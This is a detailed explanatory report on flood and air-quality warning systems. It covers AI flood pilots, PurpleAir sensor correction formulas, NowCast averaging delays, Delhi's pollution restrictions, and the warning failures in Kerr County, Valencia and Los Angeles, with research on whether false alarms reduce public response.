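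FloodAI is at an earlier stage. Northumbria University trained its models on data from Britain's weather service and the Environment Agency, and on simulated conditions for places without sensors. This is a reasonable way to fill gaps, but a good score on simulated floods would show only that the models can reproduce the simulation. The council planned to give a small group of people in the six catchments private access, while the engineering firm Arup wrote the warning messages with local residents. Volunteer flood wardens in these places already watch the water and warn their neighbours, so they could also report floods that the system misses. Funding runs until 2027, and the six small catchments may not have many floods by then.

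A similar project in Cascais, Portugal, combines sensors, physics models and machine learning for one river basin. The abstract of *Flash-Flood AI-Enhanced Early Warning System Applied to Cascais City* (Jesus, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives no accuracy figures either.

### South Dublin's reasons for caution

Eight months before the Dublin announcement, a councillor in neighbouring South Dublin proposed exploring a local warning system that used AI. Officials replied in South Dublin County Council's *Motion No. 3* (2026) that local prediction was difficult because river catchments differ in size, water can take many paths, and climate change is altering the risk at an unpredictable rate. They also wanted enough data to limit extrapolation, or forecasting for conditions outside past experience. If the highest level in the training data is 2 metres, for example, the data do not show where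 the water would go at 2.6 metres. A physics simulation can help, but nobody can check its results against observations if no flood has reached that level.

The officials also worried that people would soon lose confidence if floods did not match the predicted location or scale, and compared this to public attitudes towards yellow rainfall warnings, the lowest of Ireland's three levels. Local warnings make this problem worse, because smaller warning areas are harder to get right. If a city warns the ten streets at greatest risk and two of them flood, people on the other eight have had a false alarm, even though the forecast was more useful than a county-wide one.

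This is a stronger argument against sending every forecast to homeowners than against giving forecasts to staff. A drainage crew can usefully check ten streets even if only two are flooded. Residents need to know both how likely a flood is and what to do, and South Dublin's officials warned that unclear guidance could cause anxiety. Dublin could start by alerting staff, then include homeowners once it knows how often the alerts are right.

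South Dublin did not rule out a local system and said it would work with Met Éireann and universities on flood risk. On December 2, 2026, Met Éireann launched public flood forecasts that look up to three days ahead, with colour-coded maps for counties and coastal areas, according to The Irish Times' *New flood forecast service launched by Met Éireann* (2026). Joanna Donnelly, a former Met Éireann meteorologist, said the service did not go far enough, as Michael reported in *Met Éireann launches new public flood forecasting service* (2026).

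The new service gives Dublin a baseline for judging its AI pilot. Staff will now have a national forecast days ahead and threshold alerts from their own gauges as the water rises. To justify its cost, the AI system would have to identify floods that those two sources miss, or show in time where crews are needed, without sending them to too many dry streets.

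## Air-quality warnings from low-cost sensors and forecasts

Low-cost air sensors can give wrong readings even when they are working properly, whereas wrong readings from flood sensors usually result from damage or blockage. An air sensor may report twice as much smoke as there is, or miss most of the dust. The US government corrects readings from thousands of these sensors with an ordinary regression, which involves no AI, before showing them on its Fire and Smoke Map. Delhi depends more on forecasts, which help officials decide when to stop building work and restrict traffic.

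### Weighing particles or measuring their light

Both kinds of instrument are meant to measure PM2.5, the mass of particles less than 2.5 micrometres across in a cubic metre of air. The US reference method is to draw air through a filter for 24 hours and weigh the particles it collects. This is accurate but far too slow for a warning, so agencies also use approved monitors that report every hour. Some of these pass beta radiation through the collected particles and measure how much gets through. Others collect the particles on a vibrating element, which vibrates more slowly as it gets heavier.

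A PurpleAir sensor, the most common cheap type, costs about $250. A small fan pulls air past a laser, and a detector measures the light that the particles scatter. The sensor converts this light into an estimated particle mass. Barkjohn, Gantt and Clements (2021) note in *Development and application of a United States-wide correction for PM2.5 data* that the manufacturer calibrated the laser units on air in several Chinese cities. Different kinds of particles scatter different amounts of light per microgram, so the error in the conversion varies with the kind of pollution.

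In humid air, particles absorb water, swell and scatter more light. Reference monitors dry the air before measuring it, but a PurpleAir sensor dries it only slightly, with heat from its own electronics, so it reads too high.

Smoke particles are very small and scatter a lot of light for their mass, which also makes the sensor read too high. *An evaluation of the U.S. EPA's correction equation for PurpleAir sensor data* (Jaffe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) cites a laboratory test in which the same laser unit reported 2.5 times the true mass of wood smoke.

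Coarse dust, by contrast, makes the sensors read too low. Large particles scatter less light for their mass, and many never reach the laser because the fan is too weak to draw them in or they hit the sensor's walls on the way.

### The correction formula

Barkjohn, Gantt and Clements, who work at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), compared 50 PurpleAir sensors with official monitors at 39 sites in 16 states. The raw readings were about 40% too high on average. From almost 12,000 daily averages, they derived this correction:

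PM2.5 = 0.524 × PA − 0.0862 × RH + 5.75

PA is the sensor's raw reading in micrograms per cubic metre, and RH is the relative humidity in percent. For a reading of 100 at 50% humidity, the corrected value is

0.524 × 100 − 0.0862 × 50 + 5.75 = 52.4 − 4.3 + 5.75 ≈ 54

The correction should use humidity measured by the sensor itself rather than a weather report, because humidity inside the casing is 10 to 24 percentage points lower than outside. Humidity has the largest relative effect when the air is fairly clean. As humidity rises from 20% to 80%, the corrected value for a raw reading of 100 falls from 56 to 51, while for a raw reading of 10 it falls from 9 to 4. If the humidity sensor fails, Barkjohn and colleagues suggest assuming 50%, which changes the result by at most about 4.

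The correction reduced the typical error from 8 to 3 micrograms, at sites where the average was 9. The team also tried more complicated formulas, including one with 15 fitted coefficients besides the constant. They fitted each formula on data from all the states but one and tested it on the remaining state. The complicated formulas did no better than the simple one, and their coefficients changed more depending on which data the team left out.

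In the same test, the corrected sensors gave the right category of the US Air Quality Index on 91% of days. The index is a colour scale that runs from "Good" to "Hazardous". On 6% of days the sensors were one category too high and on 3% one too low. Most of these days were clean, however, and only about 4% of the official readings were above 20, so the 91% figure is weak evidence of how well the sensors work on smoky days.

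### Two columns of data

PurpleAir publishes two versions of each reading, labelled "cf_1" and "cf_atm", and the published formula is for cf_1. The two versions are the same up to about 25 micrograms, but in heavier pollution cf_1 is 50% higher. The worked example above therefore holds only for a cf_1 reading of 100. A cf_atm reading of 100 represents much more smoke, and its corrected value is about 80.

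Experts have confused the two labels too. PurpleAir had them swapped until late 2019. AirNow, the government service that runs the map, applied the first version of its formula, listed as April 2020, to the wrong column. In the worked example, the cf_atm reading would be about 67, and the first version would have turned it into 37 instead of 54. AirNow corrected this in September 2020, a month after it had added the sensors to the public map. A Canadian team later reported using cf_1 data when it had used cf_atm, so Barkjohn, Holder and colleagues had to revise their comparison with that team's formula (*Correction*, 2024).

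This kind of mix-up is hard to notice on an ordinary day because the two columns agree when the air is clean. It starts to distort the readings as smoke thickens.

### Very heavy smoke

At extreme concentrations the raw reading no longer rises in proportion to the smoke, and a straight-line formula gives values that are too low. Barkjohn, Holder and colleagues (2022), in *Correction and Accuracy of PurpleAir PM2.5 Measurements for Extreme Wildfire Smoke*, therefore kept the original formula up to about 300 micrograms and fitted a curve for higher values:

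PM2.5 = 0.000421 × PA² + 0.392 × PA + 3.44

Between raw readings of 570 and 611, they blend the two formulas so the result doesn't jump. The map uses a similar method, but it works from the cf_atm column and its formula starts to curve at a lower reading. The table compares the three at 50% humidity, using the map's October 2021 formula, the latest in AirNow's published list.

| Raw reading (cf_1) | Same reading in cf_atm | Original formula | 2022 study | Map's formula |
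|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| 300 | 200 | 159 | 159 | 159 |
| 450 | 300 | 237 | 237 | 290 |
| 1,000 | 667 | 525 | 816 | 856 |

At a raw reading of 450, the map shows a value over 20% higher than either of the others. Jaffe and colleagues found evidence that this is too high. They compared sensors with nearby official monitors in 28 smoke events. For every microgram on the corrected sensors, the official readings rose by 0.99 micrograms with the original formula but only 0.88 with the map's formula, so the map overstated the smoke by about 14%. (The paper's abstract calls this a slight underestimate, but by its own definition a slope below 1 means that the sensors read too high.) Above 600 micrograms, however, the original formula gave values about 20% too low.

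For a public warning, a 14% overestimate is probably safer than an underestimate. It would matter more to an employer in California, where outdoor workers must wear respirators once PM2.5 passes 500.

Around that threshold, the 2022 formula's average error is zero, but its typical error for a single hour is 89 micrograms, according to a table in *Correction and Accuracy of PurpleAir PM2.5 Measurements for Extreme Wildfire Smoke*. Overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the average, which doesn't help a supervisor looking at one reading of 450. Only 230 hours in the data fell in this range.

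The study's corrected sensors gave the right category 94% of the time, but they read too low in 12% of the cases in which official monitors showed "Hazardous" air. Those cases made up only 0.6% of the data, so they barely affected the overall score. In ordinary air, 12 of 13 sensors met the EPA's recommended performance targets, but only 5 of 15 at smoky sites did when the researchers used hourly averages. Some sensors and monitors at the smoky sites were up to 3 kilometres apart, so real differences in the smoke may explain part of the disagreement.

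### Dust storms that look like clean air

In June 2020, a cloud of Saharan dust reached the southern United States. Jaffe and colleagues studied six places where official monitors peaked at 52 to 72 micrograms per cubic meter. Corrected readings from low-cost sensors rose and fell with the monitors but were five to six times too low, so 60 micrograms of dust would appear on the map as 10 to 12, a level at which few people would change their plans.

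The researchers found the same error in a sensor at Keeler, California, beside a dry lake bed that produces local dust storms. An official monitor stands within 4 metres of the sensor, which allows a close comparison. The sensor was accurate in smoke, but its readings were five to six times too low in dust.

The map's quality checks can't detect errors caused by dust storms. Each PurpleAir sensor contains two laser units, and the map discards a reading if they differ by more than 5 micrograms and by more than 70%. This works well for faults caused by spiders, dirt and worn-out parts. In a dust storm, though, both units are wrong by about the same amount, as are all the other PurpleAir sensors in the region, so comparing nearby sensors doesn't reveal the error. AirNow advises users to suspect dust if all the sensors in an area differ from the official monitors, but that requires an official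 monitor nearby.

Jaffe and colleagues noticed that the sensor's ratio of large to small particles changes when dust is present, and used this to build a modified formula. The formula improved the readings for some dust events, and they say it needs more work. A more complex model trained on the same sensor data might do better, but it could not recover data on particles that never reached the laser.

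In Fairbanks, Alaska, corrected sensors sometimes read more than 5 micrograms per cubic meter too low in winter. The cause may be the kind of particles in Fairbanks rather than the cold, because sensors in other cold places mostly did not have this error.

### How averaging delays a warning

The colour on the map doesn't show the latest reading. It shows the NowCast, a weighted average of the past 12 hours. The Air Quality Index for particles is based on 24-hour averages, because much of the health evidence is, and the NowCast is the EPA's way of estimating that index for the current hour. AirNow's *Nowcast Overview* gives the method. It starts with a weight w:

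w = lowest hourly value / highest hourly value, but never less than 0.5

The NowCast is a weighted average of the last 12 hourly readings. The latest hour has a weight of 1, the hour before it has a weight of w, the one before that w², and so on. When pollution levels are steady, w is close to 1 and all 12 hours count almost equally. When they change quickly, w drops to 0.5 and the latest hour gets half of the total weight.

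Suppose the air has been at 10 micrograms all day, and thick smoke arrives at 2:30 p.m. and immediately raises the level to 200. The average for 2 to 3 p.m. is 105, because the smoke was present for only half the hour.

| Time | Actual level | Average of the past hour | NowCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 p.m. | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 p.m. | 200 | 105 | 58 |
| 4 p.m. | 200 | 200 | 129 |
| 5 p.m. | 200 | 200 | 164 |
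| 6 p.m. | 200 | 200 | 182 |

If a school cancels outdoor sports when the NowCast passes 150, it will do so at 5 p.m., two and a half hours after the smoke arrived. With a threshold of 100, it would cancel them at 4 p.m. Any delay in sending and publishing the data adds to the lag. The NowCast also triggers real-time messages from the government's EnviroFlash service, so those messages are equally late.

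The average also lags when the smoke clears. In an AirNow example, the latest hourly value is 21 micrograms but the NowCast is still 28.4. Someone waiting to open the windows on a hot evening could keep them closed for an hour or two after the air is clean.

A shorter average would react faster but produce more false alarms, since a passing truck or a neighbour's barbecue can affect a reading for ten minutes. The map therefore pairs the colour with an arrow, based on roughly the past 30 minutes of sensor data, that shows whether the air is getting better or worse. To filter out small fluctuations, the arrow changes only when new readings pass a category boundary by 10%. AirNow suggests using the colour to decide who needs to take precautions and the arrow for short-term choices such as opening a window.

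The low-cost sensors are most useful here. The map bases an official monitor's arrow on up to three sensors within 10 kilometres, because the monitor reports only once an hour. In the example above, the arrow could show worsening air before 3 p.m., when the colour had hardly changed. The arrow shows which category the air will reach if the present level continues. It is not a forecast and does not account for smoke that is an hour away.

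### Where the sensors are

The National Ambient Air Monitoring Conference's *AirNow Fire & Smoke Map* (2024) reports that the map had about 15,000 sensors by August 2024, more than twice as many as at its launch in August 2020. Jaffe and colleagues counted more than 700 PurpleAir sensors around Puget Sound in Washington State, compared with about 15 official monitors. In the mountains, the nearest official monitor may be 50 to 100 miles from a town under smoke, so even a sensor with a 20% error is much better than no measurement.

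Private individuals own most of the sensors, so coverage depends on who buys them. It is probably denser in wealthier districts with good internet access than in the places with the most pollution or the most people at risk. The uneven coverage also limits what the EPA knows about accuracy, since only three of the 39 sites in the original study were rural and few were near major roads, ports or airports.

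Owners also set the sensor's location themselves. Some forget to update it when they move, and others enter a false one for privacy. If someone brings an outdoor sensor into the living room, the map may show clean air on a smoky street. Trained staff installed the sensors in the original study, which avoided these problems, so the public network's errors are probably somewhat larger than the published figures.

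The government is cautious about using the sensor readings. As of June 2026, AirNow did not use them for the main index on its home page, and regulators can't use them to decide whether an area meets the legal limits for air pollution. The map has added sensors from the company Clarity and from the states of Oregon and Washington. In August 2026, EPA's *Technical Approaches for the Sensor Data* listed the two state networks as provisional while the agency reviewed their documentation.

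### Forecasting smoke that a city has rarely seen

A forecast could avoid the averaging delay, but heavy smoke is rare in most cities, and rare events are a severe test for forecasts. In early June 2023, smoke from wildfires in Canada covered New York. Davis and Dickerson (2023) reported in *Smoke from Wildfires in Canada* that so many people looked for information that traffic to AirNow passed its previous record, set in August 2020. Many visitors were probably seeing the colours, and their delay, for the first time.

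A statistical model trained on ordinary New York summers would have learned mostly how local emissions and weather affect air quality. It could not have predicted this unless its inputs included distant fires and the wind that carries their smoke. The failure might barely show in its average score. Suppose a model is wrong by 3 micrograms on 363 days of the year and by 150 on the two smokiest days. Its average error is 3.8, which looks excellent. The root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large misses, is 11.5. A list of the worst days, with the model's prediction for each, is more informative than either figure.

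The Fire and Smoke Map offers some help in anticipating smoke. It shows smoke plume outlines that analysts draw from satellite images. The satellites can't detect smoke at night or through cloud, so the outline shown at dawn dates from the previous evening. The images also don't show whether the smoke is at ground level or several kilometres up. For large US wildfires, specialists write a daily outlook for the surrounding area, but a city far downwind of a fire in another country may not have one.

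### Delhi's staged restrictions

In Delhi, severe pollution returns every winter, so forecasters have many more bad days to learn from. The city and its surroundings have a Graded Response Action Plan with four stages, which begin when India's air quality index passes 200, 300, 400 and 450. The third stage halts much construction work and bans some older cars, and the fourth keeps most lorries out of the city. Under a 2022 revision, officials are supposed to use forecasts from the national weather service and a government research institute to order the upper three stages before the index reaches their thresholds.

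Forecasts are needed partly because the index uses a 24-hour average, which lags much more than the NowCast. If the concentration suddenly doubles from 200 to 400 micrograms, the average takes 12 hours to reach 300. Restrictions triggered by the measured index would start half a day late, and builders and haulage companies also need notice to comply.

The forecast has to predict correctly whether the index will be above or below 400, and a good average score does not guarantee that. In a hypothetical 100-day winter, the index is 430 on ten severe days and 330 on the rest. One model forecasts 340 every day. Another forecasts 430 on eight of the severe days and 16 ordinary days, and 330 on the rest. Both models have an average error of 18 points, but the first misses all ten severe days, while the second catches eight and gives 16 false alarms.

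| | Average error | Severe days caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts 340 | 18 points | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Forecasts extremes | 18 points | 8 of 10 | 16 |

The two models have the same average error, but the first would never trigger the third stage. Machine-learning models are especially prone to this failure, for the same reason that many of them forecast too little heavy rain. Whether the second model's 16 false alarms are acceptable depends on how the cost of a day's restrictions compares with the harm they prevent. That comparison is harder than for an underpass, because day labourers on building sites bear much of the cost, while the benefit is spread over millions of people.

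These forecasts are difficult to score because the restrictions they prompt, such as stopping traffic and construction, may lower the pollution. Flood forecasts mostly avoid this problem because closing a road doesn't affect the rain. If a forecast of 410 leads to restrictions and the index then peaks at 390, the forecast will count as a false alarm even though it was correct when officials acted on it. The effect is probably modest on the worst days, when much of the pollution comes from outside the city, but it can matter close to a threshold. Evaluators can reduce the problem by recording which restrictions were in force each day and scoring days with restrictions separately.

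### Missing stations and water near the monitors

Delhi's index is an average across the city's monitoring stations, so it also depends on which of them are working. Suppose four stations in heavily polluted districts each have an index of 500 and six elsewhere each have 350. The average is 410, which is enough for the third stage. If two of the stations in the polluted districts stop reporting, the average falls to 388 and the city stays in the second stage, although the air hasn't changed.

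An outage on the most polluted night of the year may raise suspicion of tampering, but a power cut or an overloaded instrument can also cause one. The instrument's log can help distinguish these causes, since it may record a loss of power or a reading beyond the instrument's range. Cities can also reduce the incentive to tamper by deciding in advance what to do when a station stops reporting. For example, they might estimate its value from nearby stations or withhold the city average until enough stations report.

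Spraying water near a monitor is harder to judge, because cities also legitimately spray roads to keep dust down. Spraying a whole district lowers the monitor's reading by cleaning the air for everyone there, but if the tankers mainly circle the monitor, the reading improves while most residents breathe the same air as before. Records of the tankers' routes would show which happened.

A ring of cheap sensors around the station would work as an independent check for smoke and exhaust, but spraying mainly suppresses coarse dust, which these sensors largely miss. They could show little difference between the sprayed street and the next one even if the spraying had a large effect on the official monitor. A second reference-grade instrument a few hundred metres away would be a better check, but it would cost much more.

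## Late and mistaken public warnings in Texas, Valencia and Los Angeles

An authority can have good measurements and a good forecast and still warn people too late, warn the wrong people or give harmful advice. Such failures, none of them caused by AI, occurred during the floods around Valencia in October 2024, the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 and the Texas floods of July 2025. They arose mainly from how authorities made decisions and delivered warnings, and even a perfect detector would not have prevented most of them.

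### Kerr County on July 4, 2025

Before dawn on July 4, 2025, the Guadalupe River flooded parts of the Texas Hill Country, a region of steep valleys northwest of San Antonio. Flooding across central Texas killed at least 135 people, 117 of them in Kerr County. The table is based on the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026), except the 4:22 entry, which comes from testimony reported by The Texas Tribune (2025).

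| Time | Event | Alert to all phones in the area? |
|---|---|---|
| 1:18 p.m., July 3 | Flood watch for eight counties | No |
| 1:14 a.m., July 4 | Flash flood warning for central Kerr County, including Hunt | Yes |
| About 3:00 | River at Hunt reaches flood stage | |
| 3:19 | River flood warning for Hunt | No |
| 3:33 | River flood warning for Kerrville | No |
| 3:35 | Flash flood warning extended | Yes |
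| 3:38 to 3:43 | Forecasters phone the county's emergency coordinator and sheriff's office but reach nobody | |
| 4:03 | Flash flood emergency, the gravest category, for the Hunt area | Yes |
| 4:22 | A firefighter asks the county to send its own phone alert | |
| 5:10 | Last reading at Hunt, 37.5 feet (11.4 metres) | |
| 5:34 | Flash flood emergency for the river from Hunt through Kerrville | Yes |
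| About 6:00 | River at Kerrville reaches flood stage | |

The Weather Service aims for a lead time of at least 65 minutes. Hunt had 106. Kerrville, about ten miles downstream, had only 26, although forecasters had expected flooding there for much longer. They issued their river flood warning for Kerrville almost two and a half hours before the river reached flood stage. But that type of warning does not trigger phones, the broadcasters' alert system or weather radio, so the first phone alert for that stretch came two hours later. (The earlier warning forecast moderate flooding, which forecasters raised to major at 4:46.)

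NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency, objected to judging single towns against the 65-minute goal and pointed to its average of 99 minutes over 43 flash floods that week. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General replied that such an average hides large differences between communities.

The phone messages were also weakly worded. The 1:14 message described a life-threatening situation and advised people not to travel unless they were fleeing an area subject to flooding or were under an evacuation order. A visitor woken in a riverside cabin would have had to work out that the cabin was in a flood-prone area. From 3:35 the longer text for broadcasters included an instruction to move to higher ground, but none of the phone messages in the inspector general's transcripts did.

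Detection was also flawed. The river's South Fork had no gauge upstream of Hunt, so forecasters relied on radar and rain gauges, and phoned the county partly to learn what was happening on the ground. An upstream gauge might have let them declare the emergency before 4:03.

### Who could order people to leave

The Weather Service can warn people, but Texas law leaves evacuation orders to mayors and county judges, who are the counties' chief executives. After a flash flood warning, Kerr County's emergency plan called for "High Readiness", which could include notifying the public and evacuating low-lying areas. According to the Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026), the county judge was away, and the emergency coordinator was ill and asleep with no deputy on watch. The sheriff was asleep until 4:20 a.m. In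 neighbouring Kendall County, the coordinator stayed up with an "uneasy feeling", kept in touch with the sheriff's office through the night and opened the emergency centre at 4 a.m.

Kerr County also had CodeRED, a commercial service that sends texts and recorded calls to people who have signed up. When the firefighter requested a CodeRED alert at 4:22, a dispatcher replied that a supervisor had to approve it. A sergeant approved it one minute later. The sheriff testified that the alert went out at 5:01, but KSAT's *Flood timeline* (2025) found no record of an alert before 5:34. Good Morning America (2025) reported that the first alert came about 90 minutes after the request and that some arrived after 10 a.m.

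News coverage focused on the need for a supervisor's approval. If the testimony is right, approval took one minute and sending the alert took at least 38. Two dispatchers were on duty, both busy with emergency calls. A rule letting them send alerts without permission would have saved little time if neither was free to write one. A prewritten message, or a third person assigned only to alerts, might have helped more.

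Twenty-eight people died at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp about five miles upstream of Hunt. A faster CodeRED alert would have come too late for the camp, where someone had already called for an evacuation at 3:57. The 1:14 warning came in time, but the camp did not use it to evacuate. The director had internet access and was awake to monitor the weather, but after that warning he saw no danger to the cabins and began securing boats and equipment. The camp's written plan told campers to stay in their cabins and await instructions. Counsellors could not keep phones there, and nobody used the loudspeakers to order an evacuation. The Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees concluded that everyone could still have walked to safety until shortly after 3 a.m.

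### The same river in July 2026

Texas responded by funding sirens and gauges and tightening the rules for camps. Satija and Grunau (2026) reported in *Kerr County has new flood sirens* that, two weeks before the next flood, the county had six sirens on the Guadalupe and nine river gauges, including a new one near the headwaters. A public website called RiverHub displayed the readings. The county's new emergency coordinator said he could activate the sirens but the rules for doing so were still a "work in progress".

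In mid-July, storms brought several days of heavy rain to the Hill Country and the area to its west. *Texas Hill Country floods test new warning systems* (Keller and Boone, 2026) reported that Kerr County sent four alerts to all phones in the affected areas and the city of Kerrville sent one. Local officials had sent none in 2025. The river authority sounded three of the six sirens and left the others silent because their areas had only minor flooding. A private company had also installed 104 sirens that rising water triggers automatically. Kerrville's mayor said the new readings had helped crews close bridges and organise evacuations, and that this had saved lives. Two people died in the floods, one of them in Kerr County.

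The warnings still did not reach everyone. In Batesville, a resident whose phone was on do-not-disturb woke only after a friend called five or six times. Keller and Boone found no phone alerts from local agencies in badly flooded Uvalde County, although officials there may have used other channels.

*What another Texas flood revealed about the state's warning system* (Mallonee, 2026) describes the experience of Paul Welch, who owned a cabin on the river near Comfort. Welch stayed up to check the radar and rain gauges on RiverHub, found the readings reassuring and went to bed at midnight. Four hours later a neighbour, who had also woken him in 2025, phoned and told him to get out. The river at Center Point, four miles upstream, had risen 25 feet while he slept.

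RiverHub may have been accurate at midnight, but it showed only current readings and couldn't alert anyone who had stopped checking it. A resident would need a forecast, or an alarm triggered when the upstream gauge passes a set level. The reassuring readings may even have done some harm, since someone who hadn't seen them might have slept less soundly or set an alarm.

The drop in deaths from at least 135 in 2025 to two in 2026 cannot simply be credited to the new system, because the floods were very different, as The Texas Tribune (2026) explains. In 2025 most of the rain fell in about three hours, at night, on the small area that feeds the South Fork. In 2026 it came in several rounds, often in daylight, over a much wider region. The heaviest rain in Kerr County fell farther downriver, and the river peaked much lower in the places that had suffered the worst damage a year earlier. The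 2026 flood also did not fall on a holiday weekend, so there were probably fewer visitors. Residents remembered 2025 and took alerts more seriously, which improved the response but was not due to the sirens.

Comfort offers a closer comparison, because the river there crested slightly higher in 2026 than in 2025. But Comfort already had a siren in 2025, and KSAT's timeline puts that year's crest at 11 a.m., when most people were awake. Comparing the two floods there therefore can't establish how a new siren affects people who are asleep. A better study would ask residents which message they received first, when it came and what they did next, then compare places with and without a siren that had similar flooding. Until someone does that, it is reasonable to think that the new equipment helped, but there is no way to tell how much.

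### Valencia, October 29, 2024

The Valencia floods killed 228 people, many in the densely built towns south of the city. Newspapers and court documents call the storm a *dana*, the Spanish term for an isolated mass of cold air at high altitude that can cause torrential rain. The regional government had all day to warn residents, more time than the Kerr County forecasters had.

According to the Spanish environment ministry's timed record of the morning (MITECO, 2024), the national weather agency was announcing its highest warning level, red, by 9:01 a.m. At 9:20 the agency advised people to stay away from riverbeds, ravines and low ground. A court is investigating what happened next, and parts of the account are disputed, so the table shows the basis for each entry.

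| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5:00 p.m. | The regional emergency committee meets | Court rulings |
| 5:15 and 5:38 | A senior emergencies official proposes a phone alert | His testimony |
| 5:45 | He has a draft text ready | His testimony |
| 6:00 | The Poyo ravine is overflowing | Newspaper reconstruction |
| 6:36 | Decision to send the alert | Newspaper reconstruction |
| 6:43 | The river authority emails a warning about the ravine | Newspaper reconstruction |
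| 8:11 | Phones receive the alert | Court rulings |

The senior emergency services official attributed the delay in sending the alert to doubts about the wording, a video call with mayors, and corrections to words and accents in the Spanish and Valencian versions (Ara, *A senior Emergency Services official claims that Salomé Pradas*, 2025; Rallo, *Key Official in Dana Management on Pradas*, 2025). A technician testified that Pradas, then the regional interior minister, had ordered staff to send nothing until she authorised it (Ara, *A technician, regarding the DANA alert*). Pradas denies that her requests caused the delay.

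Whoever was responsible, 95 minutes passed between the decision and the alert. In Kerr County, sending the approved CodeRED message took at least 38 minutes. An extra hour's notice from a flood model would be a considerable technical achievement, but either government could have lost most or all of that hour between deciding to send an alert and sending it.

The Valencia alert's advice to avoid travel was also poor. La Marea's *La jueza de la dana* (2025) reports that the investigating judge called the alert "notably late" and its content mistaken, because many victims died at home, in garages or on the street. In a November 2026 order, she wrote that staying put was the wrong advice for ground floors and garages (Marco, 2026, *La jueza de la dana dice que faltaron "alertas y comunicaciones precisas"*). Telling people to go upstairs and leave their cars would have suited a city of apartment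 blocks better.

According to Ara's *The DANA judge amends a Civil Guard report* (2025), the judge also found that the weather agency and the river authority had provided enough information, and that the forecasts should have led the committee to meet that morning. In October 2026 she saw clear signs that deaths in La Torre, a district of Valencia city, could have been avoided, according to Europa Press' *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026). These are an investigating judge's conclusions, not a verdict. In September she extended the investigation by six months.

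According to Ara, the committee was preoccupied with a reservoir that threatened another river and neglected the ravine. Yet the emergency line received 2,438 calls between 5 and 6 p.m., and its overwhelmed technicians failed to tell their superiors that the ravine had overflowed. A simple program that counted flood calls by town would probably have shown where the water was, and a language model could also have summarised what callers were describing. Someone on the committee would still have had to look at the results and act on them.

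Eleven months later, the region used the same phone system to send an alert before a storm arrived. The alert went out at 3:28 p.m. on September 28, 2025, shortly after the weather agency declared a red warning, according to Ara's *The DANA judge wants to compare the last ES-Alert shipment* (2025). The judge asked the emergency department for a report on that alert so she could compare it with the earlier one.

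### The Los Angeles evacuation alert

On January 9, 2025, with two huge fires already burning, Los Angeles County prepared an evacuation warning for people near the Kenneth Fire, a smaller fire on the county's western edge. The message reached phones across a county of nearly 10 million people, most of them far from that fire. It announced an evacuation warning "in your area" without naming the fire or a neighbourhood, so recipients could not tell whether it was meant for them. The county sent a correction soon afterwards.

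Congressman Robert Garcia's inquiry into the mistake, published in May 2025 as *Sounding the Alarm*, found that county staff had drawn and saved the correct area in their alert software, made by Genasys. The software should have passed this outline to the federal system that distributes alerts to phone networks, but the outline never arrived, probably because of a network disruption. The software showed the operator no warning that the outline was missing, and the alert went to the whole county. Some phones received repeat alerts the next day, which the inquiry attributed to the phone networks, including towers that were coming back into service.

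When an alert had no outline of the target area, the software sent it to everyone. Blocking alerts without an outline would have prevented this false alarm, but could leave people with no warning during a fast fire. A confirmation screen showing the map and the estimated number of recipients would be safer than either approach. An operator who expected to reach a few neighbourhoods would notice a figure of 10 million. Genasys has since added safeguards against missing outlines.

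An AI system that drafts or targets warnings would need the same check after the last program has handled the message. Testing only the AI's output would miss an error like the one in Los Angeles, where the operator sent the correct area and it was changed afterward.

### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

Local officials in Kerr County said after the 2025 flood that they had been reluctant to "cry wolf", as Keller and Boone reported. Researchers disagree about how much false alarms discourage people from heeding later warnings. Most of the field evidence comes from tornado warnings in the United States.

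In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, controlling for other differences between them. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where an area's false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher. They did not observe how people responded to warnings, so some unmeasured difference between areas could explain part of this increase.

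Surveys have produced conflicting results on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to take protective action. But respondents' own estimates of the ratio were unrelated to the actual ratio, so it is unclear how the false alarms could have influenced them. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, found that neither a county's false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Respondents also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. For hurricanes, *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) found that an unnecessary evacuation order had little effect on people's decisions when the next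 storm came a few weeks later.

Experiments, unlike surveys, can control the number of false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn asked participants to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, based on advice from a computer. The share of false alarms varied between groups. Very high and very low shares both led to worse decisions, but a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the advice improved both compliance and decisions. The simulated task is much less frightening than leaving home at night, so the size of these effects may not carry over to floods.

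A simple calculation shows how much of the public's response a city could afford to lose to false alarms. Suppose a cautious system catches 50% of floods and 80% of residents act on its warnings. It then protects

0.5 × 0.8 = 40%

of the people at risk. A more sensitive system catches 90% of floods but gives more false alarms. It protects more people than the cautious one as long as the share who respond stays above 0.4 / 0.9, or 44%. The surveys give no sign of so steep a fall. However, few real systems can gain that much recall by lowering a threshold, and Simmons and Sutter estimated that for tornadoes the benefits of more detections and the harm from more false alarms would roughly cancel out.

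False alarms are a poor explanation for what happened at Camp Mystic, because the legislative report counted only two flash flood warnings covering the camp in June, July or August between October 2007 and the start of July 2025. They may have mattered elsewhere in the county. Raymond Howard, a city councillor in Ingram, told The Texas Tribune that he ignored the first alert because such messages came periodically. He checked the radar after the second and got out of bed after the third, in time to knock on his neighbours' doors.

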